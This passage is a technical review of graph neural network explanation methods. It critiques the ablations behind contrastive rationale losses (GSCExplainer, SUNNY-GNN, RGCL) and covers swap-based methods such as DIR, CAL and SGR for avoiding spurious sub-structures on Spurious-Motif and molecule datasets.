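| Loss | Anchor | Positive | Negatives | Positive pair in denominator | Temperature | Path to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCL, sufficiency | sampled rationale | second rationale from the same graph | rationales of other graphs | no | about 0.1 | scores multiply node vectors |
| RGCL, independence | sampled rationale | second rationale from the same graph | sampled complements of all graphs in the batch | yes | about 0.1 | scores multiply node vectors |
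| SUNNY-GNN | current rationale | rationale with edges added | rationale with edges removed | yes, with all other positives | 0.1 | scores multiply messages |
| GSCExplainer | graph with a damaged complement | same graph with different damage to the complement | graph with a damaged rationale | no | none | not specified for the top-$K$ cut |

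## What the contrastive term adds and where it misleads

In an ablation, researchers retrain a method without one of its parts and compare the results to see what that part contributes. The table shows the results of removing the contrastive loss from GSCExplainer and SUNNY-GNN, and the complement negatives from RGCL. All scores are percentages, and ± gives the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Data | Measure | Full method | Ablated | Runs |
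|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSCExplainer | MUTAG (4,337 molecules) | agreement | 81.1 | 74.7 | not stated |
| GSCExplainer | NCI1 | agreement | 77.8 | 68.6 | not stated |
| SUNNY-GNN | Citeseer | accuracy | 71.26 ± 0.7 | 69.01 ± 1.2 | 5 |
| SUNNY-GNN | Citeseer | sufficiency error | 0.46 ± 0.5 | 1.78 ± 0.4 | 5 |
| SUNNY-GNN | Citeseer | change on removal | 79.25 ± 2.4 | 76.50 ± 1.4 | 5 |
| RGCL | eight molecule datasets | average ROC-AUC | 73.16 | 72.60 | 10 per dataset |

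Agreement is how often the GNN makes the same prediction from the rationale alone as from the whole graph. The sufficiency error is the share of nodes whose prediction switches between right and wrong when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. Change on removal is the share whose prediction switches in this way when the rationale is removed, so higher is better.

### GSCExplainer: large gains, no spread

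Wang and colleagues tested GSCExplainer on two molecule datasets, MUTAG and NCI1, whose molecules average 32 bonds each. They used five rationale sizes, from 50% to 90% of the bonds. Removing the contrastive loss lowered agreement at every size on both datasets, by a reported average of 6.4 points on MUTAG and 9.1 on NCI1. GSCExplainer scored below OrphicX, an earlier explainer that tries to model cause and effect, without the loss, but beat it by 4.8 points on MUTAG and 1.1 on NCI1 when the loss was included.

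The paper gives no standard deviations, and some results look noisy. For example, the ablated version's agreement on NCI1 fell from 65.4% to 63.3% when the rationale grew from 50% to 60% of the bonds, although a larger rationale should normally preserve the prediction better. Differences of about two points may therefore mean little, but the average gains are well above that.

Wang and colleagues also explained predictions about single nodes. In BA-Shapes, where a node's label depends on its position in a house motif, the contrastive loss raised agreement from 63.2% to about 95% for rationales of five or six edges. For seven to nine edges, the gain was about 4.5 points. (Judging by the percentages, the test set seems to have about 68 nodes, in which case 4.5 points is three nodes.) In Tree-Cycles, agreement was 100% with or without the loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the loss matters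 most when the rationale is small. The BA-Shapes results support this, but in NCI1 the gain was larger when the rationale kept 90% of the bonds (10.7 points) than when it kept half (5.2 points).

These experiments also test only half of what the contrastive loss is for, because agreement measures sufficiency and not necessity.

### SUNNY-GNN: a smaller gain with better evidence

Deng and Shen ran their ablation on Citeseer, a network of 3,327 scientific papers linked by citations, with 120 labelled papers for training. The underlying model was a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The 2.25-point gap in accuracy is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error, based on the spread between runs, is about 0.6 points. The rise in the sufficiency error is just as clear. The difference in change on removal is less certain, at about twice its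 standard error.

A plain GAT that used the whole graph reached 69.68%. SUNNY-GNN was about as accurate as this without the contrastive loss, and about 1.6 points better with it. Across six datasets and two types of GNN, SUNNY-GNN had the highest accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On Pubmed, another citation network, its accuracy stayed close to the plain GNN's as the number of labelled nodes fell from 80 to 20, while GSAT's did not. This fits the idea that comparisons between graphs make up for scarce labels.

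The effect on the rationales is harder to judge. Even without the contrastive loss, keeping only the rationale changed whether the prediction was right for fewer than 2% of nodes, which left little to improve. The figures for change on removal are also puzzling, because a model with 71% accuracy can go from right to wrong on at most 71% of nodes. A score of 79% would mean that at least 8% of nodes went from wrong to right when their rationale was removed, unless Deng and Shen calculated the score on a different set of nodes.

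Neither ablation shows why the loss helps. Removing it also removes the randomly altered graphs that the encoder trains on, and training on altered graphs might help even if the method chose which edges to alter at random. Other parts of a model can matter too. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) classifies images by linking visual concepts in a graph. In one of its ablations, most of the benefit came from message passing between concepts, and contrastive learning added little on its own.

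### RGCL: most of the gain comes from one dataset

RGCL's ablation does include a random control. Li and colleagues trained a GNN on two million unlabelled molecules, then fine-tuned it on eight datasets covering properties such as toxicity. The test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules. The score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a molecule with the property above one without it. Choosing nodes at random instead of by their learned scores lowered the average from 73.2% to 70.8%. Learning which nodes to keep therefore raised the average by about 2.3 points, compared with less than 0.6 for the complement negatives.

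That smaller gain depends heavily on one dataset, MUV, where the complement negatives added 3.0 points. They lowered the score on ClinTox by 0.9 points and raised it on the other six datasets by between 0.15 and 0.8 points. Without MUV, the average gain is 0.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs on almost every dataset.

MUV and ClinTox are also the two datasets on which RGCL was trained differently from its rivals. Ji, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking Dimensional Rationale in Graph Contrastive Learning from Causal Perspective* that RGCL was fine-tuned for 300 passes over the data on ClinTox and 50 on MUV. When they used 100 passes for both, RGCL's score fell from 83.4% to 76.4% on ClinTox and from 76.7% to 72.6% on MUV. Its average across the eight datasets fell to 71.8%, slightly below the 72.1% of JOAOv2, a method that chooses automatically among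 random alterations.

Ji and colleagues proposed a competing method, so they had an interest in this result. The ablation could still be fair if both versions of RGCL used the same number of passes. But about two-thirds of the benefit from complement negatives comes from one dataset, where the score can change by four points depending on how long the model is fine-tuned.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments shows why a baseline matters. They fed the GNN's graph vectors to a separate classifier, without fine-tuning the GNN. On the 188-molecule MUTAG set, RGCL reached 87.7% accuracy, but an untrained GNN with random weights reached 87.4%. Across eight datasets, average accuracy was 76.2% for RGCL, 75.7% for GraphCL (which alters graphs at random) and 70.2% for the untrained GNN.

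### What RGCL's node scores can explain

Despite these gains, RGCL's node scores do not explain the finished classifier, which no longer uses them and may rely on atoms that had low scores.

Li and colleagues also compared the scores with the judgement of two chemists, who had marked the important atoms in a set of mutagenicity molecules. For each molecule, Li and colleagues selected as many top-scoring atoms as the chemists had marked, and 78.9% of these matched. This measures plausibility, but it has no random baseline. Random selection would match 50% of the time if the chemists marked half of the atoms, but only 17% if they marked one in six. The test also takes the size of the rationale from the chemists' marks, which aren't available for a new molecule.

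An extractor trained without mutagenicity labels can't have learned which atoms cause mutations. Its selections may match the groups that chemists mark because those groups contain nitrogen and oxygen, which are rarer than carbon in these molecules and so help to tell them apart.

The digit graphs suggest more directly that the scores measure something other than evidence for a class. In two examples, patches in the centre of the digit had the highest scores, patches just around it had the lowest, and background patches at the edge of the image were in between. Li and colleagues explain that adding a patch near the ink can turn one digit into another, while adding background makes the training examples more varied without changing the digit. On this account, a background patch can get a moderate score because it is useful for training, even though it doesn't help identify the digit.

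### Rationales that contain most of the graph

The pre-training molecules average about 27 atoms, so a rationale at RGCL's recommended setting of 80% has about 21. A chemist would learn little from such a list about which atoms matter. The list can be shortened by keeping only the top-ranked atoms, as in the comparison with the chemists, but the contrastive loss doesn't measure whether those few atoms are enough on their own.

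GSCExplainer's rationales for molecules are also large. For a molecule with 32 bonds, the rationale contains between 16 and 29 of them, while a nitro group has three. At 29, the explainer only has to find three bonds that can be removed without changing the GNN's prediction.

High agreement is easier to reach at these sizes, and the results include no random selection of the same size for comparison. A GNN that classified every reduced molecule as mutagenic would still score about 55% on MUTAG, because roughly that share of the molecules is mutagenic. With half the bonds, PGExplainer scored 59.3% and GSCExplainer 75.1%. GSCExplainer clearly preserves more of what the GNN uses, but the test can't show whether it singled out the nitro group or kept it along with a dozen other bonds. The BA-Shapes results are more informative here because a house has six edges and the rationales had five to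 nine.

### When the vectors separate but the selection is wrong

A contrastive loss can be low for a bad rationale. Suppose a GNN classifies a molecule by its nitro group, but GSCExplainer selects the carbon ring. The positives then contain the whole ring and a damaged nitro group, while the negatives contain the whole nitro group and a damaged ring. GSCExplainer's own encoder can lower the loss by responding strongly to rings and ignoring nitro groups. If GSCExplainer had selected the nitro group, the encoder could have lowered the loss by doing the opposite.

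Only GSCExplainer's prediction loss can show whether the GNN used the nitro group or the ring, and with the probabilities in the earlier invented example, that loss would differ by just 0.01 between them.

The mistake may reinforce itself, because GSCExplainer appears to use the same encoder to score edges and to compare graphs. As the encoder learns to ignore nitro groups, its node vectors contain less information about them, which makes it harder for the scoring network to select them later.

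The contrastive term may be misleading if its loss keeps falling while agreement with the GNN stays the same, or if the complement preserves the prediction about as well as the rationale does. Another useful check is to train the encoder on a random split of the edges. If the contrastive loss falls almost as far as it does with the learned split, a low loss is weak evidence that the selection is right.

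### False negatives

The loss can also push apart graphs that should stay together. *Homophily-aware Heterogeneous Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines false negatives as nodes from the anchor's own category that the loss treats as negatives. The same problem arises with whole graphs. If half the molecules in one of RGCL's batches of 256 share a property, so do about half of the 510 negatives in the sufficiency loss. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) says that, for images, false negatives make the model discard meaningful information and take longer to converge.

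GSCExplainer can create false negatives from a single graph. Suppose a rationale includes the three bonds of a nitro group, and a negative loses each bond in the rationale with 10% probability. The nitro group stays intact in 73% of the negatives, because $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The contrastive term then pushes away graphs that still contain the evidence, which trains the encoder to respond to irrelevant bonds. At a 50% removal probability, the group stays intact in only 12.5% of negatives.

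The image survey describes methods that remove suspected false negatives, treat them as positives or give them less weight. In *Negative Metric Learning for Graphs*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a second network to learn a distance measure that separates false negatives from true negatives.

SUNNY-GNN uses labels to give unreliable examples less weight. Without these confidence weights, its accuracy on Citeseer fell from 71.26% to 70.48%, and its sufficiency error rose from 0.46% to 1.28%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The weights may help, but five runs aren't enough to be sure. Removing the distance weights, which give difficult comparisons more weight, had almost no effect on the sufficiency error and lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points.

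### Settings that change the result

RGCL's performance fell at a **temperature** of 0.05 and also above 0.2. Li and colleagues add that different datasets may need different temperatures.

The **weight** of the contrastive loss varies even more between methods. SUNNY-GNN multiplies it by 0.01, while RGCL multiplies its complement loss by 0.1 and performs worse with high weights. *SAC-GCL* (2026), which makes its comparison graphs by reducing each graph to its densely connected core, was most accurate with a weight of 0.6. These losses have different formulas and purposes, so a weight that works well for one can't be assumed to work well for another.

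For GSCExplainer, Wang and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 14 negatives and got the best agreement with 6 or 10. They suggest that too many negatives make the model overemphasise differences, but the formula doesn't support this. It leaves the positive pair out of the denominator, so the total push away from the negatives stays the same however many there are, and adding more only divides that push among them. The drop at 14 may have another cause, or it may be noise.

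The best **perturbation ratio**, which controls how many edges GSCExplainer deletes to make its comparison graphs, rose with the size of the rationale. Wang and colleagues reason that a large rationale must lose more edges before its meaning changes. For instance, if it contains two nitro groups, damaging one would leave the other intact. A ratio chosen for rationales with half the graph's edges may therefore be too low for those with 90%.

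### Deleting structure also deletes features

Ji and colleagues object to selecting nodes and edges at all. A node that looks unimportant still has features, and a low-scoring edge still carries messages, so removing or weakening either can destroy useful information. *SAC-GCL* similarly reports that compressing graphs too far removed important structure and reduced accuracy.

Ji and colleagues' alternative, DRGCL, keeps structural selection out of the training objective and instead learns a weight for each dimension of the graph's vector. To motivate this, they kept random subsets of the dimensions in GraphCL's vectors and set the rest to zero. Some subsets gave better predictions than the full vector, and others gave worse ones.

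The learned weights contribute little. On the same eight molecule datasets, DRGCL averaged 72.5%, compared with 71.9% without the weights. Most of DRGCL's advantage over GraphCL's 70.8% came from a separate loss that makes the dimensions less redundant. On six of the datasets, fixing every weight at 0.3 gave an average of 71.0%, compared with 71.2% for learned weights.

The objection is also mainly about prediction. An explanation has to leave something out, and a chemist couldn't tell from a list of important vector dimensions which atoms to look at. But the objection does raise a problem for using contrastive results as evidence about rationales. If deleting an edge changes a prediction, the cause may be the edge's place in the structure or the loss of the features that passed along it.

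### Particle jets and protected rationales

Two papers from 2026 use rationales to improve contrastive training. *Quantum Rationale-Aware Graph Contrastive Learning for Jet Discrimination* presents QRGCL, which adapts RGCL to particle physics. The model has to tell whether a jet, a spray of particles produced by a collision, started from a quark or a gluon. QRGCL replaces RGCL's extractor with a simulated quantum circuit that scores each particle. Each particle needs its own quantum bit, so the graphs contain only the seven particles with the most momentum perpendicular to the beam.

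QRGCL reached the highest AUC in the comparison, 77.5% with a standard deviation of 0.9. Its quantum extractor has 45 adjustable parameters, compared with 1,073 for the classical version, but the whole model has about 126,000 because of its large encoder. An earlier version of the paper reports an accuracy of 71.5% for QRGCL, while two ordinary GNNs with about 5,000 parameters each reached 73.9%. That version also says QRGCL outperformed the other models, while the published abstract calls its performance "competitive".

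The comparison between the two extractors is mixed. With seven particles, the classical extractor had a slightly higher AUC in one set of tests, 76.3% to 75.9%. In another set, the quantum extractor's AUC fell from 78.8% to 71.1% and then rose to 77.0% as the amount of alteration increased, so a single result may not be reliable. The experiments measure how well QRGCL classifies jets, not whether its classifier relies on the highest-scoring particles.

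In *Explanation-Preserving Augmentation for Semi-Supervised Graph Representation Learning*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) use rationales to protect important structure during contrastive training. They train a GNN and an explainer on a small set of labelled graphs, usually 50. The explainer then selects a rationale in every graph, and the method alters only the parts outside it. A new encoder learns from these altered graphs, and a separate classifier takes the encoder's vectors as input.

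They prove that this can matter a lot in a modified version of BA-2Motifs. One class has a house attached to a random base. In the other class, a proportion $q$ of the graphs have a five-node ring, and the rest have only the base. A house becomes a ring if it loses the edge across it, so random deletion makes the two hard to tell apart. With enough unlabelled graphs and a deletion probability above 0.3, the error rate approaches $q/2$. If the method never damages the house, the error rate approaches zero.

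The gains on real data are smaller. Protecting the rationale gave higher accuracy in 25 of 30 comparisons on six molecule and protein datasets, but most differences were smaller than the standard deviation over ten runs. One of the clearest gains was on MUTAG, where accuracy rose from 80.3% to 86.0% when graphs were altered by dropping nodes. With edge dropping, it rose only from 85.8% to 86.1%.

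Chen and colleagues also replaced increasingly large shares of each rationale with other edges. Accuracy fell as the rationales became less faithful, with correlations of about 0.8 in absolute value for both measures of faithfulness. This shows that corrupting a good rationale harms training, but not that the more faithful of two real explainers would give better results.

The rationale here explains the first GNN, and the final classifier may use different evidence. The proof also assumes that the method protects the right motif. If the explainer instead selects a pattern that happens to correlate with the label in the 50 labelled graphs, the method will preserve it in every altered graph and damage the part that determines the label.

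## Keeping out sub-structures that merely co-occur with the label

A spurious sub-structure, or shortcut, co-occurs with the label in the training data without determining it. For example, if nitro groups cause mutagenicity, but most of the mutagenic molecules in a training set contain both nitro groups and carbon rings, the rings are a shortcut. Training on the label does little to make the extractor select the nitro groups over the rings. The contrastive losses of RGCL, SUNNY-GNN and GSCExplainer don't solve this problem, because they treat whatever the extractor currently selects as the evidence.

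Molecules that contain only one of two co-occurring sub-structures would help show which one determines the label, but the training data may contain few of them. Several self-explaining GNNs therefore create artificial examples by combining the rationale from one graph with the complement of another (the part outside its rationale), and train the classifier to predict the first graph's label. If the rationale determines the label, changing the complement should not affect the prediction.

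### Spurious-Motif

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from Spurious-Motif, the synthetic dataset on which Miao and colleagues tested GSAT. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 18,000 graphs. Each graph consists of a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) attached to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the motif determines the class. In training, each motif has a partner base, on which it appears with probability $b$, and it appears on each of the other two bases with probability $(1-b)/2$.

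At $b = 1/3$, knowing the base does not help predict the class. At $b = 0.9$, a model that uses only the base is right 90% of the time in training, but only a third of the time on the randomly paired test graphs. Researchers can therefore vary $b$ to change the strength of the spurious correlation without changing the true rule.

### Why swapping should help

The method rests on an assumption about the data. Let $C$ be the part of the graph that determines the label $Y$, and $S$ the rest. $S$ may well predict the label on its own, as a tree predicts a cycle, but it should add nothing for someone who already knows $C$:

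$$Y \perp S \mid C$$

Suppose a training graph labelled "cycle" consists of a cycle attached to a tree. If the extractor correctly selects the cycle, the method might attach it to a ladder from another graph and keep the label, which is still right. If the extractor selects the tree, the method might replace the cycle with a house, producing a house on a tree that is still labelled "cycle". Wrong selections thus produce mislabelled examples, which raise the loss.

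An extractor can avoid this pressure by selecting the whole graph, which leaves nothing to swap, so these methods also need a size limit.

The assumption that swapping preserves the label can also fail. Tan and colleagues count a nitro group as the cause of mutagenicity only if it is attached to a benzene ring. By that rule, moving a nitro group from a ring to a carbon chain should change the label, but a swapping method would keep it. The method would then penalize the extractor for a selection that is only slightly too small.

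### DIR: penalising uneven losses

Wu and colleagues call their method DIR, for "discovering invariant rationales". It works as follows:

1. A GNN scores the edges, and DIR keeps a fixed share of them as the rationale (25% on Spurious-Motif).
2. A second GNN encodes the rationale and the complement separately.
3. One classifier predicts the label from the rationale, and another predicts it from the complement.
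4. DIR combines each complement's prediction with the predictions from all the rationales in the batch, and computes the average loss for each complement.
5. Training lowers the mean of these losses plus $\lambda$ times their variance.

After training, DIR predicts from the rationale alone.

The variance term penalises rationales that work well with some complements and badly with others. In the invented example below, the first two complements come from mutagenic molecules and the third from a non-mutagenic one. The losses for the ring are low when the attached complement contains a nitro group and high when it doesn't.

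| Rationale | Loss with complement 1 | Complement 2 | Complement 3 | Mean | Variance | Total at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.352 |
| Ring | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.102 | 0.402 |

Without the variance term, the ring would have the lower loss because its mean is lower. The nitro group has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ from 0.0001 on MNIST-75sp to 100 on Graph-SST2. On Spurious-Motif they used 0.01, which would add only 0.001 to the ring's loss in this example, so the mean probably influences training on that dataset more than the variance does.

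DIR never joins the rationale to the new complement as a graph. It multiplies the rationale's class scores by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the complement's scores:

$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_R \odot \sigma(\hat{y}_S)$$

Here $\hat{y}_R$ and $\hat{y}_S$ are the scores from the rationale and the complement, and $\odot$ multiplies them class by class. The complement's classifier has its own loss, which trains only that classifier, so it can learn the shortcut freely. When a cycle is attached to a tree, this classifier favours "cycle", which lowers the combined loss and leaves the rest of the model little to learn from the graph. When a cycle is attached to a wheel, it favours the wrong class and the loss rises, so training concentrates on graphs where the shortcut fails.

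The complement's classifier seems to learn the false correlation. At $b = 0.9$, the average uncertainty of its predictions was 0.53 nats, compared with 1.10 for guessing and 0.39 for a classifier that had learned the correlation exactly.

### Swapping vectors instead of graphs

CAL, which Sui, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (2022), gives soft scores to both nodes and edges. It computes one vector for the rationale and one for the complement, and trains on three losses:

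$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{uniform}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{swap}}$$

The first loss is the cross-entropy for predicting the label from the rationale. The second is lowest when the prediction from the complement gives every class the same probability. For two classes, it is zero at 50/50 and 0.22 nats at 80/20. For the third, CAL adds the rationale's vector to complement vectors from other graphs and computes the cross-entropy for the rationale's original label.

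The uniform loss requires the complement to be uninformative about the label on its own, whereas swapping assumes only that it is uninformative once the rationale is known. On Spurious-Motif at $b = 0.9$, the correct complement is the base, which predicts the label 90% of the time. CAL can therefore lower the uniform loss by wrongly moving part of the base into the rationale. It can also lower the loss by training the complement's classifier to output equal probabilities for every input, in which case the loss gives the extractor no training signal.

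GREA, also from 2022, adds vectors in the same way to save computation. In *Rationalizing Graph Neural Networks with Data Augmentation*, Liu, Inae and colleagues (2024) apply GREA's approach to single nodes as well as whole graphs and call the method RGDA. RGDA creates two kinds of training example. One keeps only the rationale's vector, and the other replaces the complement's vector with one from another graph in the batch.

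A batch of 32 graphs gives 1,024 combinations of rationale and complement. Building each combination as a graph would mean running the GNN 1,024 times, while RGDA runs it on the 32 original graphs and then does 1,024 vector additions. The extra examples matter most for small datasets, and Liu and colleagues note that popular polymer datasets have only about 600 graphs. Working with vectors also avoids having to decide where to attach a nitro group to a new molecule and whether the result could exist.

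For predictions about whole graphs, RGDA's saving weakens the explanation because RGDA runs all the GNN's layers before separating the nodes. By then, the nitrogen's vector in nitrobenzene contains information about the ring, so replacing the ring's vector doesn't remove the ring's influence. DIR avoids this leak because its second GNN encodes only the selected subgraph. For predictions about single nodes, RGDA limits the leak by separating the messages as they pass between nodes.

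Information also leaks in the other direction, because each layer carries information about the nitro group to more of the ring carbons. A complement vector from the last layer may therefore contain evidence that belongs to the rationale. Yue and Zhang (2026), in *面向图分类任务的互补感知证据提取方法* ("Complement-aware Rationale Extraction Method for Graph Classification Tasks"), address this with a method called CaR. In a step they call echo learning, CaR takes complement vectors from earlier layers as well as the last one. It then combines them with rationales to make new examples. A contrastive loss pushes rationale and complement vectors apart.

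Yue and Zhang report better predictions and more accurate rationales than earlier methods on one synthetic dataset and several real ones. But early-layer complements don't remove information about the ring from the rationale's own vector. Yue and Zhang acknowledge that they chose the layers largely by experience, and that the best choice may depend on the dataset and the depth of the network. They add that the combined examples may not resemble real data, which could make training less stable.

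Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Graph Rationalization*, think adding two graph vectors is too crude to represent how a rationale and a complement interact. Their method, FIG, keeps a vector for each node and passes all the vectors through a Transformer layer, which updates each one with a weighted mix of the others. This layer learns to raise the loss by mixing complement nodes into the rationale, while the rest of the model learns to lower the loss by selecting nodes that still support the correct prediction after the mixing. Xu and colleagues point out that without this adversarial training, the layer could learn to leave every node unchanged, and FIG would become an ordinary classifier.

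Xu and colleagues report that FIG did better than 13 other methods across seven real datasets. Its rationale is weaker than DIR's as an explanation, because the Transformer layer still receives both the rationale and its complement after training, so the classifier can use information from the complement. A faster version first condenses the graph into eight virtual nodes and selects some of those. Each virtual node is a weighted mix of all the real ones, so the selection doesn't single out any atoms.

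### Comparing graphs with the same label

CIGA, from *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), uses an InfoNCE-type contrastive loss instead of swapping. The positive is the rationale of another graph with the same label, and the negatives are rationales of graphs with other labels. The idea is that graphs of the same class share the part that determines the class, while their other parts vary.

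On Spurious-Motif, two graphs of the same class always share a motif. They share a base 37.5% of the time at $b = 0.5$ and 81.5% at $b = 0.9$. The contrast still favours the motif at $b = 0.9$, but by much less, so it helps least when the base is most strongly correlated with the label.

CIGA could also select the wrong subgraph if a class has more than one cause. Suppose one molecule is mutagenic because of a nitro group and another because of an amino group, and both have a ring. The ring is then the only substructure the two rationales could share, and the contrastive loss would reward selecting it.

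GRBE, the method in *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* (December 2024), combines contrast with swapping. Its contrastive loss compares altered versions of the same graph to refine the selection. GRBE then mixes the complements of different graphs and attaches the mixtures to rationales. If it mixed two complements at a time, a graph in a batch of 32 could get 465 mixtures from the other graphs, instead of 31 single complements. Because GRBE works on the graphs themselves, it avoids the leak between node vectors, but it must join the pieces sensibly. It improved on earlier methods by an average of 7.65% in identifying rationales and 6.11% in classification.

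### Extra guidance for the extractor

All these methods still learn mainly from labels, and a wrong selection early in training produces bad swaps later. *Cooperative Classification and Rationalization for Graph Generalization* (Yue, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces C2R, which gives the extractor a second source of guidance, a classifier trained on whole graphs alongside the self-explaining model. A generator alters each whole-graph vector to imitate a different environment, and the classifier learns to still predict the same label. C2R then pulls each rationale's vector towards the vector of its whole graph. Finally, it infers new environments from the complements and uses them in the next round.

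C2R is risky because a whole graph contains the shortcut. If the classifier hasn't learned to ignore the shortcut, C2R trains the rationale to reproduce it.

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from shortcut*, train a model to learn the shortcut instead of trying to ignore it. They assume that GNNs pick up shortcuts before they learn the real rule, so their method, SGR, trains an ordinary GNN for only two to four passes over the data and then freezes it. A second model learns to select rationales whose vectors share little information with those of the frozen GNN, and complements whose vectors share a lot. SGR also swaps complements by adding vectors, and penalises the mean and variance of the resulting changes in prediction.

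To test the assumption, Yue, Liu and colleagues took 3,000 graphs with no false correlation and added 1,000 more, each with a cycle attached to a tree. After two passes, the loss was close to zero on the added graphs but not on the others. This shows that the added graphs are easy to learn, but it doesn't show that the GNN learned them from the tree. About two-thirds of the training graphs with a tree also contain a cycle, so a GNN that used only the tree and had learned the right probabilities would have a loss of about 0.4 on the added graphs. Since the loss was much lower, the GNN was either overconfident or also using the cycle.

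On MolBACE, a dataset of real molecules, SGR did best when the frozen GNN had trained for three passes, and got gradually worse with more. That fits the idea that the GNN learns shortcuts first and real evidence later. It also means that users have to tune how long the GNN trains.

### How much does swapping help?

Wu and colleagues compared DIR with a plain GNN and with a version of DIR without the variance term. The table gives each model's test accuracy on Spurious-Motif in per cent.

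| | No false correlation | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.9 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

DIR is ahead throughout, and the variance term accounts for 1.6 points on average. In the first column, the plain GNN was surprisingly right only 43% of the time, even though there was no false correlation to mislead it. This is probably because the test graphs are much bigger, with 89 nodes on average compared with 25 in training. Wu and colleagues included large bases to widen the gap between training and test data.

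Accuracy on this dataset therefore depends on handling larger graphs as well as avoiding the shortcut. DIR leads the plain GNN by 6.3 points at $b = 0.9$, but it already leads by 4.0 points when there is no shortcut. The false correlation lowered the plain GNN's accuracy by 9.4 points and DIR's by 7.2, measured from the first column to the last, so DIR is modestly more resistant to shortcuts.

The experiments also used accuracy on validation graphs without the false correlation to decide when to stop training. Someone with only biased data could not do this.

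DIR's rationales were better than the other methods' but still poor. With no false correlation, an average of 26% of its five top-ranked edges belonged to the motif, compared with 21.5% for the next-best method. At $b = 0.9$, the figures were 19% and 15%.

Yue, Liu and colleagues later compared more methods on their own version of the dataset, using a GIN encoder and five random seeds. The last column is the ROC-AUC on MolHIV, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV.

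| Method | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ | MolHIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GIN | 39.5 | 38.7 | 37.7 | 74.5 |
| DIR | 44.4 | 48.9 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| CAL | 47.3 | 55.4 | 44.7 | 73.4 |
| RGDA | 42.5 | 53.3 | 45.7 | 77.1 |
| GSAT | 45.2 | 55.7 | 47.3 | 75.2 |
| SGR | 49.4 | 56.9 | 46.6 | 79.5 |

GSAT never swaps complements, yet it does about as well on Spurious-Motif as the methods that do. SGR's lead over GSAT at $b = 0.5$ and $b = 0.7$ is small compared with SGR's standard deviations of 10 and 12 points. Every method except the plain GIN did better at $b = 0.7$ than at $b = 0.5$, even though the shortcut is stronger at $b = 0.7$. Differences between the generated datasets, or noise, seem to affect the results as much as the false correlation does.

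Another of their results suggests the same thing. Ordinary GNNs trained at $b = 0.5$ were almost 100% accurate on test graphs with the same bias, but the GIN's accuracy fell to 39.5% when motifs and bases were paired at random. The shortcut can't explain so large a drop, because half of the biased test graphs already have a motif on a base that isn't its partner, and a model that is nearly always right must classify most of those correctly. Random pairing only raises their share to two-thirds. If nothing else changed, a model with 5% errors on the biased test set would have at most 6.7% on the randomly paired one. Something else must differ between the two test sets, possibly the size of the graphs again.

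DIR's results on real molecules vary with who ran it. Wu and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 77.1% on MolHIV, slightly above their plain GNN's 76.2%. Yue, Liu and colleagues got 63.0% with one encoder and 42.6% with another, which is worse than random guessing. Wu and colleagues' version kept 80% of each molecule's bonds, so a chemist couldn't learn much from it about which atoms matter.

SGR has the clearest advantage on MolHIV, where it scores five points above the plain GIN with a standard deviation of less than one. This is evidence that it predicts better on molecules with unfamiliar core structures. MolHIV has no marked rationales, so the result can't show whether SGR selects the right atoms.

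### What the data cannot decide

Spurious-Motif may be easier than real tasks because the motif always determines the label. At $b = 0.9$, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0 when predicting from the motif and 0.39 when predicting from the base. If training finds the motif, using it gives a lower ordinary loss than using the base, even without swapping. Real labels contain errors, and real causes may depend on things the graph leaves out, so the causal sub-structure may not fully determine the label.

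In an invented dataset with two classes, each graph has one of two motifs and one of two bases. The motif and the base each match the label in 80% of graphs, independently of each other. Both match in 64% of graphs, only the motif in 16%, only the base in 16%, and neither in 4%. Swapping the words "motif" and "base" leaves all four figures the same.

Swapping can't break this tie. Whether the extractor selects the motif or the base, the method attaches random versions of the other part and keeps the label, and the losses have the same mean and variance. If the base instead matched the label in 90% of graphs, the losses would favour the base, even if it would no longer predict the label on new data.

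In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove that, without further assumptions, no method can identify the invariant part by generating new environments from the training data. Knowing where each graph came from would help. For example, if the base matches the label 95% of the time in one laboratory's data and 85% in another's, while the motif matches 80% of the time in both, comparing the laboratories shows that the base is the unstable part. If the two sets are pooled without a record of their origin, only the averages of 90% and 80% remain, and the base wrongly appears to be the better choice because its average is higher.

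Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two assumptions that make the problem solvable. The first is that the data vary enough to show every spurious part behaving differently in different environments. The second is that whichever part is more strongly tied to the label, invariant or spurious, is the same in every environment. Their method, GALA, trains an assistant model that tends to rely on the spurious part. It then uses the assistant's mistakes to find graphs where that part is misleading, and looks for what they share with correctly classified graphs of the same class.

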